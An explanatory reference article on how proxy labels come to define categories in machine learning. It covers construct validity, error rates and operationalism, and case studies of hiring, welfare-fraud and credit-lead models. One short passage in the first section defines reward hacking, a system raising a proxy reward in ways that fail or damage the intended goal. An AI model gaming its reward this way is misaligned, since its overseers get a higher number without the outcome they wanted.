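# How proxy labels become the working definition of a category in machine learning

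## Proxy labels, and when a proxy starts to act as a definition

A proxy label is a recorded value that the builders of a machine-learning system use as the correct answer because their data do not contain what they want to know. A hospital that wants to find the patients who most need care may use what each patient cost, and a parole board that wants to know who will commit another crime may use convictions. Builders often pick such substitutes because the column already exists. Some work well enough, but others end up determining who counts as sick, dangerous or eligible, whatever the official definitions are. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, because of the ordinary way a classifier learns.

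### How a classifier learns

Supervised classification sorts new cases into categories by learning from past cases that already have an answer. Each case has features, which are the facts the system may use, and a label, which is the answer it should give. Google's beginner tutorial *Supervised Learning* uses the example of a weather model whose features include temperature, humidity, cloud coverage and air pressure, and whose label is the amount of rain. During training, a program compares the model's prediction for each example with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. If the model predicts 1.15 inches of rain and the label is 0.75, the adjustment lowers the next prediction.

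In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the Perceptron, a machine that used 400 photosensors to sort 20-by-20-pixel images into two classes. According to *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), the machine computed a weighted sum of the pixels, put the image in one class if the sum was positive and in the other if it was not, and corrected its weights whenever it got an image wrong. Hardt and Recht think present-day practice is surprisingly close to the pattern classification of the 1960s. In both, an answer certainly counts as wrong when it disagrees with the label. If the person who sorted the training pictures labeled a cat as a dog, the procedure counts the machine as mistaken until it classifies that cat as a dog.

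Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a case counts as a member of the category. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. A cut-off of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a cut-off of 0.95 sends only the first. The right cut-off depends on how rare spam is and on how much worse it is to lose a real message than to let a junk one through. That second judgement has to come from outside the model.

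Before putting a model to use, developers test it on held-out data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. This guards against a model that has only memorised its training examples. But the held-out examples normally come from the same dataset and have the same kind of label. *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how computer scientists build an algorithm with one part of human labellers' answers and evaluate it afterwards. Testing on held-out data can therefore show whether the model learned the label, but not whether the label was worth learning.

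### Rain, umbrellas and the notation

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* illustrates proxy labels with a developer who wants a yes-or-no label for "is it raining?" but whose dataset has no rain data. If photographs are available, the developer might use pictures of people carrying umbrellas as the label. The glossary notes that this proxy may be unreliable, since people in some cultures may be more likely to carry umbrellas for sun than for rain. It advises choosing "the least horrible proxy label candidate".

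Rain is the *construct* here, the thing we want to know about but cannot observe directly. It is an easier construct than medical need, because anyone who was there could have observed it. The presence of umbrellas is the *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the construct. It is also the *target variable*, the quantity the model learns to predict. The *proxy label* is the value recorded for a single case, such as the "yes" attached to one photograph, and it serves as the correct answer in training or testing.

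Three symbols keep these apart, and they follow the usage of Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*:

- **Y\*** is the construct: whether it was raining.
- **Y** is the recorded proxy: whether the photograph shows umbrellas.
- **X** is the set of features: say, the humidity, air pressure and cloud coverage at that hour.

Guerdan and colleagues split the building of a predictive model into two steps. In the measurement step, the builders decide how the recorded data stand for Y*. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict the result of the first step from X. The second step can be learned from data, but the first depends on assumptions about how Y relates to Y*, because the data don't include Y*. Builders often leave these assumptions unstated. When they use a label simply because it is already in the data, they adopt what the paper calls a "de facto" measurement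 model, which assumes that Y* = Y. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and machine judgement that make this assumption.

A measurement's *construct validity* is the degree to which it captures the construct it is supposed to measure. The same label can be sound in one place and poor in another. For example, umbrellas are a fairly good proxy for rain in a rainy city and a worse one in a sunny city.

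The meaning of *ground truth* is less settled. Google's glossary defines it as "Reality. The thing that actually happened." *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, says that the term generally means information known to be true on objective evidence, but that in AI it means the training data that teach an algorithm its answers. The article adds that developers then measure accuracy against those data. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) records a usage in which ground truth is "whatever labelers label". *Position* (2026), a paper at a leading machine-learning conference, argues that every ground truth results from a series of human decisions, which researchers should report with their results.

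Mixing these usages could lead readers to take "The model agrees with the ground truth 95% of the time" as a claim about the weather, even if the labels only record umbrellas. From here on, "ground truth" means the labels a system is scored against, whether or not they accurately measure the construct.

Some systems learn from reward instead of labels. The system acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and training changes how the system chooses actions so that the expected total goes up. When that number stands in for a goal that nobody can score directly, it is a *proxy reward*. The system may then learn reward hacking, which means raising the number in ways that fail to achieve the goal or damage it.

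### Three ways to count errors

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs of a street, 200 were taken in rain and 800 in dry weather. A model flags 240 of the 1,000 as rain.

| | Raining | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as rain | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The *false alarm rate* is the share of true non-members that the system flags, here 80 of the 800 dry photographs, or 10%. The *miss rate* is the share of true members that it fails to flag, here 40 of the 200 rainy ones, or 20%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true members, here 160 of 240, or about 67%. Google calls the false alarm rate the false positive rate. It reports recall instead of the miss rate. Recall is the share of true members that the system flags, or one minus the miss rate.

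Unlike the other two, precision depends on how common the category is. If the same model, with the same error rates, is used in a desert town where only 10 photographs in 1,000 show rain, it finds 8 of the 10 and raises 99 false alarms, so its precision drops below 8%. A model with a low false alarm rate can therefore be wrong about nearly all the cases it flags.

Reports often give figures other than these three. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) says that outside evaluations of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening condition, found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and produced alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. The 67% is a miss rate, but the 18% counts patients with and without sepsis together, so one cannot calculate a false alarm rate or precision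 from it without knowing how many patients had sepsis.

All three definitions are based on *true* members, which means Y*. A developer who has only Y will compute them against Y and can get very different results. Suppose the model in the table predicts umbrellas perfectly, so the 240 photographs it flags as rain are exactly the ones that show umbrellas. It has no false alarms, no misses and a precision of 100% when scored against the umbrella labels, but it still has every error in the table when scored against rain, and further training on umbrellas won't remove any of them. Chouldechova and colleagues turned this into a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the test to developers.

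### Proxy discrimination is a different problem

"Proxy" has another meaning in the literature on fairness. Google's glossary has a separate entry for this sense, which it defines as an attribute that stands in for a sensitive attribute, as a postal code may stand in for race. If a lender deletes race from its data, the model can still recover much of it from the applicant's address. People usually call this proxy discrimination. The proxy here is one of the features, X, and the objection is that the model uses information it should not use.

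A proxy label stands in for the outcome of interest as the model's prediction target, Y, and the complaint is that the model is trained to predict the wrong thing. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) uses a parole board example to separate this problem from that of proxy features. The board's data cannot show which former prisoners reoffended, because some offenders escape detection and courts sometimes convict innocent people, so an analyst predicts reconviction within five years instead. Tschantz grants that this could also be called "proxying", but sets it aside by assuming that everyone accepts the label. He examines whether features such as a postal code can be used to reconstruct race, and whether the model's output depends on them.

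The remedies also differ, because removing the postal code from the features does not replace reconviction as the label, or vice versa. One system can have both faults, and a label can introduce discrimination by itself. St George's Medical School had an admissions algorithm that was trained on past admissions decisions and learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, cites it as a case of a proxy outcome that encodes old bias. Removing features would not have fixed the cause, because the prejudice was in the decisions the model was trained to reproduce.

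### A test for operative definitions

An *operative definition* is whatever settles in practice who or what belongs to a category. A proxy has become one when it meets all three parts of the test below, which is original to this reference.

1. Decisions follow the label.
2. The system's success is scored against the same label.
3. Nothing in the ordinary course of work can overrule the label with independent evidence about the construct.

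The first part is whether anything happens to people because of the label or a model's prediction of it. Installing a system is not enough. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations, so the tool did not determine who was considered suited to which programme.

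The second part, scoring a model against the same label, is common practice. Coston observes that evaluators who cannot see the intended outcome tend to pick one reasonable proxy and treat it as that outcome, and warns that this can validate a model that is accurate about the proxy and wrong about the target. In her example from British welfare, the Department for Work and Pensions wanted to identify fraud, but fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish. It used inaccuracies in claims as the outcome instead, and these include honest mistakes. A model scored this way is marked correct whether it flags a fraudster or a claimant who misread the form, so its accuracy figures don't separate the two.

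The third part matters most. Umbrellas do not become the definition of rain for anyone who can look out of the window, because that person can check for rain without relying on umbrellas. A spam filter can be corrected in the same way whenever a user finds an invoice in the junk folder and moves it back to the inbox. Evidence is independent only if it can be wrong in different ways from the label. A second rater who follows the same instructions barely counts as independent evidence, and another million rows of the same column do not count at all.

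"Ordinary course of work" excludes rare audits and journalists' investigations. In the welfare case, independent investigations later found that the algorithm's error rates differed systematically by characteristics that included age and disability, but such findings depend on outsiders taking an interest. Whether the label had become the working definition of fraud depends on what normally happened after a flag. Evidence about fraud could still overturn the label if an investigator had to establish intent before a claimant lost money, but not if the inaccuracy alone was enough.

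A proxy can meet all three conditions and do little harm. In an exercise in Google's *Datasets*, a company wants to mail helmet coupons to bicycle owners but has data only on who recently bought a bicycle. Suppose it mails the coupons to recent buyers, scores its model on purchases and never checks who owns a bicycle. For the company's purposes, a bicycle owner is now anyone who recently bought a bicycle, even as a gift, and the result is some wasted postage. The test detects that nobody would notice if the proxy drifted away from the construct, but it doesn't measure how far apart the two are or how much harm the difference does.

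Some categories can't be checked directly. No instrument measures the "toxicity" of an online comment or success in a job, and if every ground truth is a construction, as *Position* argues, then so is any evidence against a label. The third part can still apply, because such evidence can depend on different choices from the label. A rain gauge depends on human choices about where to put it and how much water counts as rain, but these are separate from people's decisions to carry umbrellas, so its readings can show when umbrellas are a poor guide to rain. Several imperfect sources can provide a similar check for toxicity if they fail for different reasons. Operationalism poses a more radical objection. It holds that a concept means nothing beyond the procedure for measuring it, which would mean there was never a separate Y* for the label to miss.

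## Whether a measurement can define a concept

Percy Bridgman, the Harvard physicist who gave operationalism its best-known statement, had practical reasons to worry about what measurements mean. His laboratory produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), every existing gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones. Einstein's special theory of relativity had also unsettled him. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, but they had never specified how to check. Once Einstein did, the answer turned out to depend on how the observer is moving.

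Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, concluded that a concept is "synonymous" with the set of operations used to measure it. We measure the length of a house lot, for example, by laying a rod along it end over end and counting. For Bridgman, "length" means only that procedure, and a quantity that no procedure could measure has no meaning. He therefore considered Newton's absolute time meaningless, which is a stronger claim than saying that it does not exist.

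The psychologist Edwin Boring had already taken a similar position in his own field. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Boring (1923) wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". He called this a narrow definition and a starting point, which psychologists should keep only until further observation let them extend it. He would have preferred a technical term, because the everyday meaning of "intelligence" is much broader. US Army tests had put the average American's "mental age" at about fourteen, and people concluded that theirs was a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring replied that the figure described only the capacity the tests measured, and some competent army surgeons had scored low on them.

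His caution didn't help much, because psychologists had kept the ordinary word and the public still read it in the ordinary sense. The journalist Walter Lippmann had warned of a related problem in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), which was that people easily mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a foot rule because its results are numbers.

### Two instruments, two concepts

If a concept is the set of operations used to measure it, two instruments must measure two different things. Bridgman accepted this and thought that, strictly, each set of operations should have its own name, so the length a surveyor finds with a rod and the length an astronomer infers from light are separate concepts. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts of length and temperature would then multiply without end, and that science would lose any hope of a simple, unified account of the world.

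The 1927 view that a measurement defines its concept has an even odder result in machine learning. Suppose one hospital predicts medical need from spending and another from diagnoses, and they rank the same patient differently. On this view, each hospital has its own concept of need, so the rankings do not conflict and nothing one hospital learns can correct the other.

Bridgman let scientists use a single name where two procedures gave the same numbers wherever both worked, though he regarded this as a practical convenience. He later softened his operationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he admitted in 1938 that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". At a symposium in 1953, he said that theorists could use any mental construction they liked, so long as the theory connected to something measurable at some point,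 and complained that he had created "a Frankenstein".

Donald Gillies, another philosopher, made the objection that bears most directly on proxy labels. People ask whether a method of measurement is valid, and they get useful answers. The question would make no sense if the method defined the concept, because the method would then be valid by definition. In the 18th century the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which vaporised mercury and melted glass. He noticed that clay shrinks at very high temperatures and based a scale on the shrinkage. When he converted the scale to Fahrenheit, the reading for his air furnace was 21,877 degrees.

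The chemist John Frederic Daniell doubted Wedgwood's clay temperature scale. Silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat, as chemists had learned by ruining silver crucibles, yet Wedgwood's figures put its melting point at four and a half times the temperature of red heat. Daniell could show that something was wrong with the scale from what people already knew about fire, fuel and melting metal, without a better thermometer.

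### A construct's place in a network

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" while trying to specify what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the reasoning in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They defined a construct as an attribute that psychologists assume people have and expect to show up in test performance. A construct gets its meaning from what they called a nomological network, a system of laws or expected regularities that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. To be acceptable in science, a construct must have at least some connections in this network that reach observations.

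In their example, a psychologist thinks that a test measures proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed an exam. That result could reflect either anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find a correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. None of these findings defines anxiety, and if any one of them turned out to be mistaken, the psychologist would still have the rest.

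Psychologists often validated a test by comparing it with a criterion, such as a psychiatrist's rating, but by the same reasoning the criterion has no special authority. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test that treats counting dots as a sign of rigidity may sample that trait just as well, or as badly. If the test result and the psychiatrist's rating conflict, the rating is not right by default. In machine learning, the psychiatrist's rating would be the ground truth, and on this account it deserves only as much trust as the evidence for it supports.

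Researchers can sometimes put bounds on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the construct. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation they have in common. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores is unrelated to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does draw on creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. That share then seems to lie between 36% and 84%, a wide range but much more informative than calling the test "valid".

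People can also come to trust a measure over the criterion that first justified it, which Cronbach and Meehl call the "bootstraps" effect. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. Later they trusted thermometers over touch, because different observers agreed on the readings, measured melting points were consistent, and the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale was similarly trusted at first because its results tended to match teachers' judgements. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl write, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would look for whatever was holding back the child's achievement or distorting the teachers' opinions, rather than blame the test.

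The thermometer example is uncomfortable because a proxy that has become a working definition also overrides the judgements it once had to match. To the teachers, the two situations look the same. The difference is that the thermometer had stable melting points and a theory to support it, while a label that nobody has compared with anything else overrides their judgements only because the institution uses it.

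Cronbach and Meehl accepted that researchers adopt a construct without ever proving it correct, and that they can validate a test publicly only if they share roughly the same network. If one researcher takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the first that a test is valid may convince the second that it is not. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 recommendations, so the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

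### Categories made out of data

Cronbach and Meehl assumed that the psychologist was trying to measure something about the person. Many commercial and military systems seem to work without that assumption. Cheney-Lippold (2017), in *We Are Data*, calls the categories they use "measurable types". Gandy (2018), reviewing the book in *John Cheney-Lippold, We Are Data*, quotes his definition of them as classifications, observed in the world and converted into data, that become models for profiling people. Cheney-Lippold puts such categories in single quotation marks to distinguish a 'terrorist', whose data fit the model, from a terrorist, who takes part in terrorism. In his opening example, a Predator drone can kill someone for being a 'terrorist'.

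In *The Crisis of Social Categories in the Age of AI*, John-Mathews and Cardon (2023) take a milder case from the same book. Google needs only an estimate that a user's behaviour is, say, 74% 'female', regardless of whether the user identifies as male, female or neither. An advertiser might be satisfied with that figure even if it misrepresents who the user is.

The measurable type has a modest and a radical reading. On the modest reading, data create a second category alongside the familiar one, and this second category has real power over people. On the radical reading, the data category replaces the familiar one, so that being a terrorist now consists in fitting the data category 'terrorist'. The publisher's summary suggests the radical reading with its claim that algorithms "determine who we are". Cheney-Lippold's quotation marks favour the modest reading, since he would not need them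 if there were only one category.

*We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) shows how people make such categories. Jaton did fieldwork with a group of scientists who were designing an algorithm for saliency detection, which means picking out the parts of an image that attract a viewer's attention. He found that formulating the problem was slow, collective work that drew on the scientists' habits, skills and values, and that this work produced their ground-truth database.

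The choice of database affected the group's standing. Its model was meant for complex photographs with more than one object in focus. It did worse than finely tuned rivals on pictures with a single object, and the work was rejected for this reason. The choices behind a ground truth also affect how an algorithm behaves outside the laboratory. Suchman (2025), in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, quotes Jaton's observation that such an algorithm to some extent reproduces its ground truth whenever it processes new data.

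This is good evidence that people construct ground truths, but it doesn't follow that a ground truth cannot be mistaken. Researchers could still show the same photographs to new viewers and find that these viewers look somewhere else.

Scores pose another problem for the radical reading, because a score does not itself put anyone in a category. In Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues' *Comment and Reply* (2025), the sociologist Rogers Brubaker argues that scoring is an alternative to classification. The scoring company FICO places borrowers on a scale from 300 to 850, and lenders choose their own cut-offs. Brubaker calls the resulting groups "nonce-classifications", made for a single use. The American mortgage company Fannie Mae alone has six minimum scores for manually underwritten loans, from 620 to 720, depending on the loan type and the borrower's finances.

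Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy reply in the same exchange that scores and categories are two views of the same data. They start with a table of car accidents by sex, location and seat-belt use, and calculate a risk factor for each group, such as 0.300 for women in rural areas without a seat belt and 0.035 for men in cities with one. The same model can also give each individual a score. People also turn scores back into categories, such as "subprime" or "bad credit", which become familiar labels for kinds of borrower.

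Their arithmetic is right, but Brubaker's point about who draws the line still matters. Anyone who says the category is the system's output has to say which output they mean. The same score of 650 puts a borrower above some of Fannie Mae's cut-offs and below others.

### What error rates presuppose

Suppose the radical reading is correct and a terrorist is simply anyone the system flags. If D is the system's output, then Y\* = D. The false alarm rate and the miss rate are both zero, and precision is 100%, because the people flagged are exactly the terrorists. This would hold for any system, even one that flagged people by tossing a coin. Error rates would therefore be uninformative, which is Gillies's objection in numerical form.

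The people who build and run these systems treat the measurement and the concept as different things. The US National Security Agency calculated false alarm and miss rates for a program that searched phone records for possible al-Qaeda couriers, which assumes that the program can be wrong about who is a courier. John-Mathews and Cardon describe designers of hiring software who want intelligent, motivated and competent candidates, know that these qualities are not in the data, and look for approximations. Credit scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the borrower. Fourcade and Healy point out that when banks cut credit card limits during the 2008 financial crisis, many customers' scores fell although the customers had done nothing differently. If the score defined creditworthiness, the banks would have made those customers less creditworthy by lowering their limits.

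Published error rates usually compare the output with the labels, so they show only that the category is not the output. A defender of the radical reading can still hold that the category is the label, with Y\* = Y. But then correcting a label would be impossible. A developer who found a cat labelled as a dog and changed the entry would be changing what "dog" means, yet everyone involved would say that the developer had fixed a mistake.

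Bridgman supplies a better reply. He thought that we learn what a term means by watching what people do with it and ignoring what they say about it. An agency may talk about false alarms and still treat every person on its list as an enemy, which is why the idea of an operative definition is useful. But what people do with the term also includes calculating error rates, raising a cut-off because too many innocent people are above it, and apologising to someone whom the system flagged by mistake. These practices make sense only if a person can be on the list without being an enemy.

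The argument shows that the people who use these words mean something beyond the system's output, but it cannot show that this thing exists. Witch-hunters, for example, distinguished real witches from the falsely accused even though there were no witches.

The radical reading survives only as a claim about power. A proxy can govern decisions without changing what the word means, just as a referee's decision to award a goal settles the score even when the replay shows that the ball never crossed the line. Gandy mentions another of Cheney-Lippold's cases, in which an algorithm identified a disabled man as 'undeserving' of emergency transport to hospital, which amounted to a death sentence. The algorithm's answer prevailed, but to explain what was wrong with it, we have to be able to say that he needed the ambulance. Suchman makes a parallel distinction about warfare, between whether a weapon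 hits its intended target and whether the person was a legitimate target, which better aim cannot settle.

Customers can also rely on a category's ordinary meaning. Facebook built its "multicultural affinity" categories from behaviour such as the music people liked. According to Fourcade and Healy, the categories were worth using because advertisers treated the ethnic groups behind them as real. This also made them a legal problem. After journalists showed in 2016 that advertisers could use the categories in rental housing advertisements, civil rights groups took legal action, and in 2019 Facebook removed the option for housing and other sensitive kinds of advertisement.

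### Categories with no further fact

Constructivists can accept these points about couriers and ambulances and still object that some other categories are partly defined by a measurement. Reaching the minimum credit score is part of what makes an applicant eligible for a certain Fannie Mae loan, so an applicant one point below it is not an eligible person who was misclassified. John-Mathews and Cardon note that social scientists have similarly criticized national indicators such as the unemployment rate as statistical constructions. There is no exact number of unemployed people until officials decide how much work counts as having a job. Suchman cites Geoffrey Bowker and Leigh Star's argument that classification systems help produce the things they describe, and the philosopher Ian Hacking has argued that people change in response to the categories others put them in.

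The constructivists are right about these cases, but an official decision about eligibility can still be mistaken by the rule's own standard, because a clerk can enter the wrong income or open the wrong file. The lender also chose the cut-off to predict repayment. Even if "eligible" has no meaning beyond the rule, the rule could be a poor guide to whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

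One way to tell whether a measurement defines a category or is only evidence for it is to check the rule that attaches consequences to the category. If a lending rule sets a minimum score, the score settles whether an applicant meets that condition, but under a rule based on something else, the score is only evidence. International humanitarian law, as Suchman describes it, distinguishes civilians from people who are in combat and pose an imminent threat. It does not mention phone records, so a shopkeeper whose phone moves like a courier's is still a civilian, whatever the system outputs.

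Many categories fall in between, because the rule uses a vague word such as "toxic" or "deserving". Two careful judges may disagree about a sarcastic comment without either being wrong, which supports the constructivist view. But a comment that thanks a stranger for directions is not toxic, and a classifier that flags it has made a mistake.

Institutions can also change the rule. In the British welfare case, if Parliament redefined fraud as any inaccuracy in a claim, every claimant who had misread the form would legally be a fraudster, and the system's measured precision would rise without any change to the model. Those claimants would still not have lied, and people would need a new word for claimants who had lied.

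## How practitioners choose what a model will predict

The people who build a predictive model can change what it treats as fraud, sickness or talent by picking a different column of data, and few people outside the team may hear about it. They start with an aim, list outcomes that could stand for it, look at the data their organisation already holds and train a trial model. If the results are poor, they often go back and revise the target. Researchers who studied real teams found them still choosing the target after they had begun training models, although practical guides tend to put this choice at the start of a project.

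### An aim without a definition

Before software can find good employees, someone has to define "good" in a way the software can use. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, imagine an employer who wants personable sales staff. This quality is hard to define and measure, so the employer might settle for sales figures, which are easier to monitor. A good employee then means one with the highest predicted sales, and an applicant who would be good at training new colleagues gets no credit for it.

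The choice of target can also have legal consequences. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) showed that it can affect whether a hiring model has a disparate impact, meaning that the model disadvantages a legally protected group, whether or not it uses group membership. Suppose men at a firm have higher sales than women because managers gave them the better territories. A model that predicts sales will then favour men. According to Passi and Barocas, an uneven target is not illegal discrimination by itself, since the employer may have a sound business reason for it. But if another target would serve the business equally well with a smaller disparity, the employer could have avoided the harm.

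Having to pick a definition can be useful. In his slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) argues that formalising a problem can make a project's beliefs, values and goals explicit and give people a chance to debate what the problem is. An employer who has to write down "highest sales" as the model's target may realise that this is not what the firm needs.

People sometimes object to the aim itself. Some American universities predict how large a discount each applicant needs in order to enrol. In an example that Passi and Barocas take from *The Atlantic*, a university splits a $20,000 scholarship, enough to cover a poor student's full tuition, into four scholarships for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of these students pays the remaining $15,000 a year, which brings in $240,000 over four years. Making the model more accurate would not address the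 objection that poorer students lose out. One writer they cite blames the university's goal, and another thinks data mining itself invites such goals. Passi and Barocas reply that both accounts leave out the work of turning a goal into something a model can predict.

### How a good lead became a credit score

Passi and Barocas observed this work during six months of fieldwork in 2017 at an American e-commerce and media company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. They describe a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had low credit scores or little credit history. The trade calls these people leads. The project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

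Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some judged leads by salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all accepted that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they agreed to judge leads by whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Dealers had different approval processes, so the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to approve them.

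A model could learn this only from dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers reported which ones they had approved, because they had little incentive to. The data scientists advised the company to start collecting this information. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

The team chose credit scores, which weigh heavily in loan approvals. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges, because US law barred it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. The team hoped to predict the missing scores, but CarCorp's suppliers used different, overlapping ranges, such as 476–525 and 451–500. Market research and industry wisdom suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of getting a loan, so the team reduced the problem to two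 classes and defined a good lead as someone with a score above 500.

The trial models failed. Many leads were in the 476–525 range, which straddles the cut-off, and the models could separate those above the cut-off from those below it only slightly better than chance. Adding free tax data by zip code did not help. The team would have had to buy a commercial dataset to find out whether it was better, and decided not to. Two months later, the company halted the project.

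Passi and Barocas call this a "chain" of proxies. The credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for the person's ability to get finance, which stood in for quality. Each substitution was reasonable, but the errors can add up. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, and their errors were independent, the credit score would correlate only about 0.51 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) with quality, which CarCorp set out to improve. The two would share about a quarter of their variation.

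The business analyst later blamed the failure on the difficulty of telling apart people with different kinds of bad credit, which was a problem with predicting the score. He did not mention the earlier difficulty of deciding what a good lead was, which suggests that even in hindsight he saw the aim as predicting the score rather than finding good leads.

The choice of target would have mattered to borrowers. Under the matching plan, someone with a score of 480 could still have reached the dealer most likely to lend to them. Under the credit-score plan, no dealer might have seen their details, even if dealers had financed similar people before. But matching would have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, and the credit-score plan might have introduced dealers to customers they had overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not think either plan is clearly fairer. The team never explicitly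 debated which was fairer, so it did not use the opportunity for debate that Barocas describes. Costs, business needs and the available data had much more influence on the target.

CarCorp's cut-off of 500 never became a working definition because the company abandoned the project before the model could affect any decisions. The case shows how one team chose a target, though Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects.

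### Making do with the data at hand

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, looked for the same process in other workplaces. In late 2023, they interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, for about an hour each. The participants described a past project and then worked through an invented one. The health-care version asked them to predict the "medical acuity" of emergency patients, using outcomes such as hospital admission, death in hospital or a return visit within three days. The interviewers asked which outcome best measured acuity, showed how well a model could predict each one, and asked again.

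In the textbook approach to measurement, a researcher defines a concept, designs a way to measure it and then collects the data. Guerdan and colleagues found that the data scientists they studied mostly worked in the other direction, starting from data collected for another purpose. They call this *bricolage*, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with whatever materials are at hand. The data scientists weighed five criteria when judging a possible prediction target.

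| Criterion | Question | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the outcome capture the concept? | A long stay in an emergency department may reflect staff shortages, not sickness |
| Predictability | Can a model predict it accurately enough? | An education researcher required a minimum accuracy score before going ahead |
| Simplicity | Can colleagues understand and maintain it? | An essay-scoring team gave up a model with several outcomes because it made the code less reliable |
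| Portability | Will it work in other places? | A veterinary project used coarse health records so that its model could work across clinics |
| Resource requirements | What will it cost to build and run? | A maths-tutoring developer did not want extra tests to take up school time |

The participants also had five ways to improve a target that failed one of these criteria. They could copy a target from an earlier project, combine several outcomes, replace one outcome with another, use an outcome that was easier to obtain after checking it against a better one, or refine the definition of the outcome they had.

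Copying saved time but could go badly wrong. The essay-scoring team adopted the most prominent accuracy measure in its field, and the resulting model almost never gave the top mark of six. Some students rewrote their essays 30 to 60 times trying to get a perfect score. The team then chose a different measure so that students had some chance of getting one.

An education researcher measured students' "academic work ethic" by predicting their grades from their test scores and treating lower grades than predicted as a sign of poor work ethic. Illness or a part-time job could produce the same gap. But the researcher also taught some of the students and noticed that those with low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework. The predictions also matched later dropout and graduation fairly closely. This is some evidence that the measure captured something relevant, though dropout could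 also reflect illness or money problems.

The veterinary team refined its labels by hand. A data scientist and a vet read clinical notes to find animals that the current definition of a disease misclassified, and then changed the definition. They repeated this 20 to 30 times. The data scientist would accept 10% of diseases being mislabelled if the definition covered the main features of the disease. Here, the vet could overrule the label, at least while the team was developing it.

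### Why swapping favours what is recorded

One health researcher wanted to predict "health complications" of diabetes and started with a cardiovascular outcome. When this proved hard to predict, the researcher switched to a measure of kidney function, which was more closely related to the available biomarkers. The change was controversial because some of the model's input biomarkers were closely related to the definition of the new outcome. The model could therefore look accurate partly because its inputs already contained much of the information it was supposed to predict.

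A trial model's accuracy measures only how well it predicts the recorded outcome. A team that swaps one outcome for another and keeps the one with the best accuracy will therefore tend to choose an outcome that closely resembles its existing data, and that outcome could be the one furthest from the concept the team wants to predict.

A fixed accuracy requirement makes practitioners more likely to choose an outcome because it is easy to predict, even if it is a worse measure of the category. The education researcher who studied work ethic required an AU-ROC of 0.7. AU-ROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a category above a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a model predicts one outcome that tracks medical need closely with an AU-ROC of 0.66, and another that tracks it loosely with an AU-ROC of 0.85.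 A team that applies the 0.7 rule would reject the first outcome, although it is the better measure of need.

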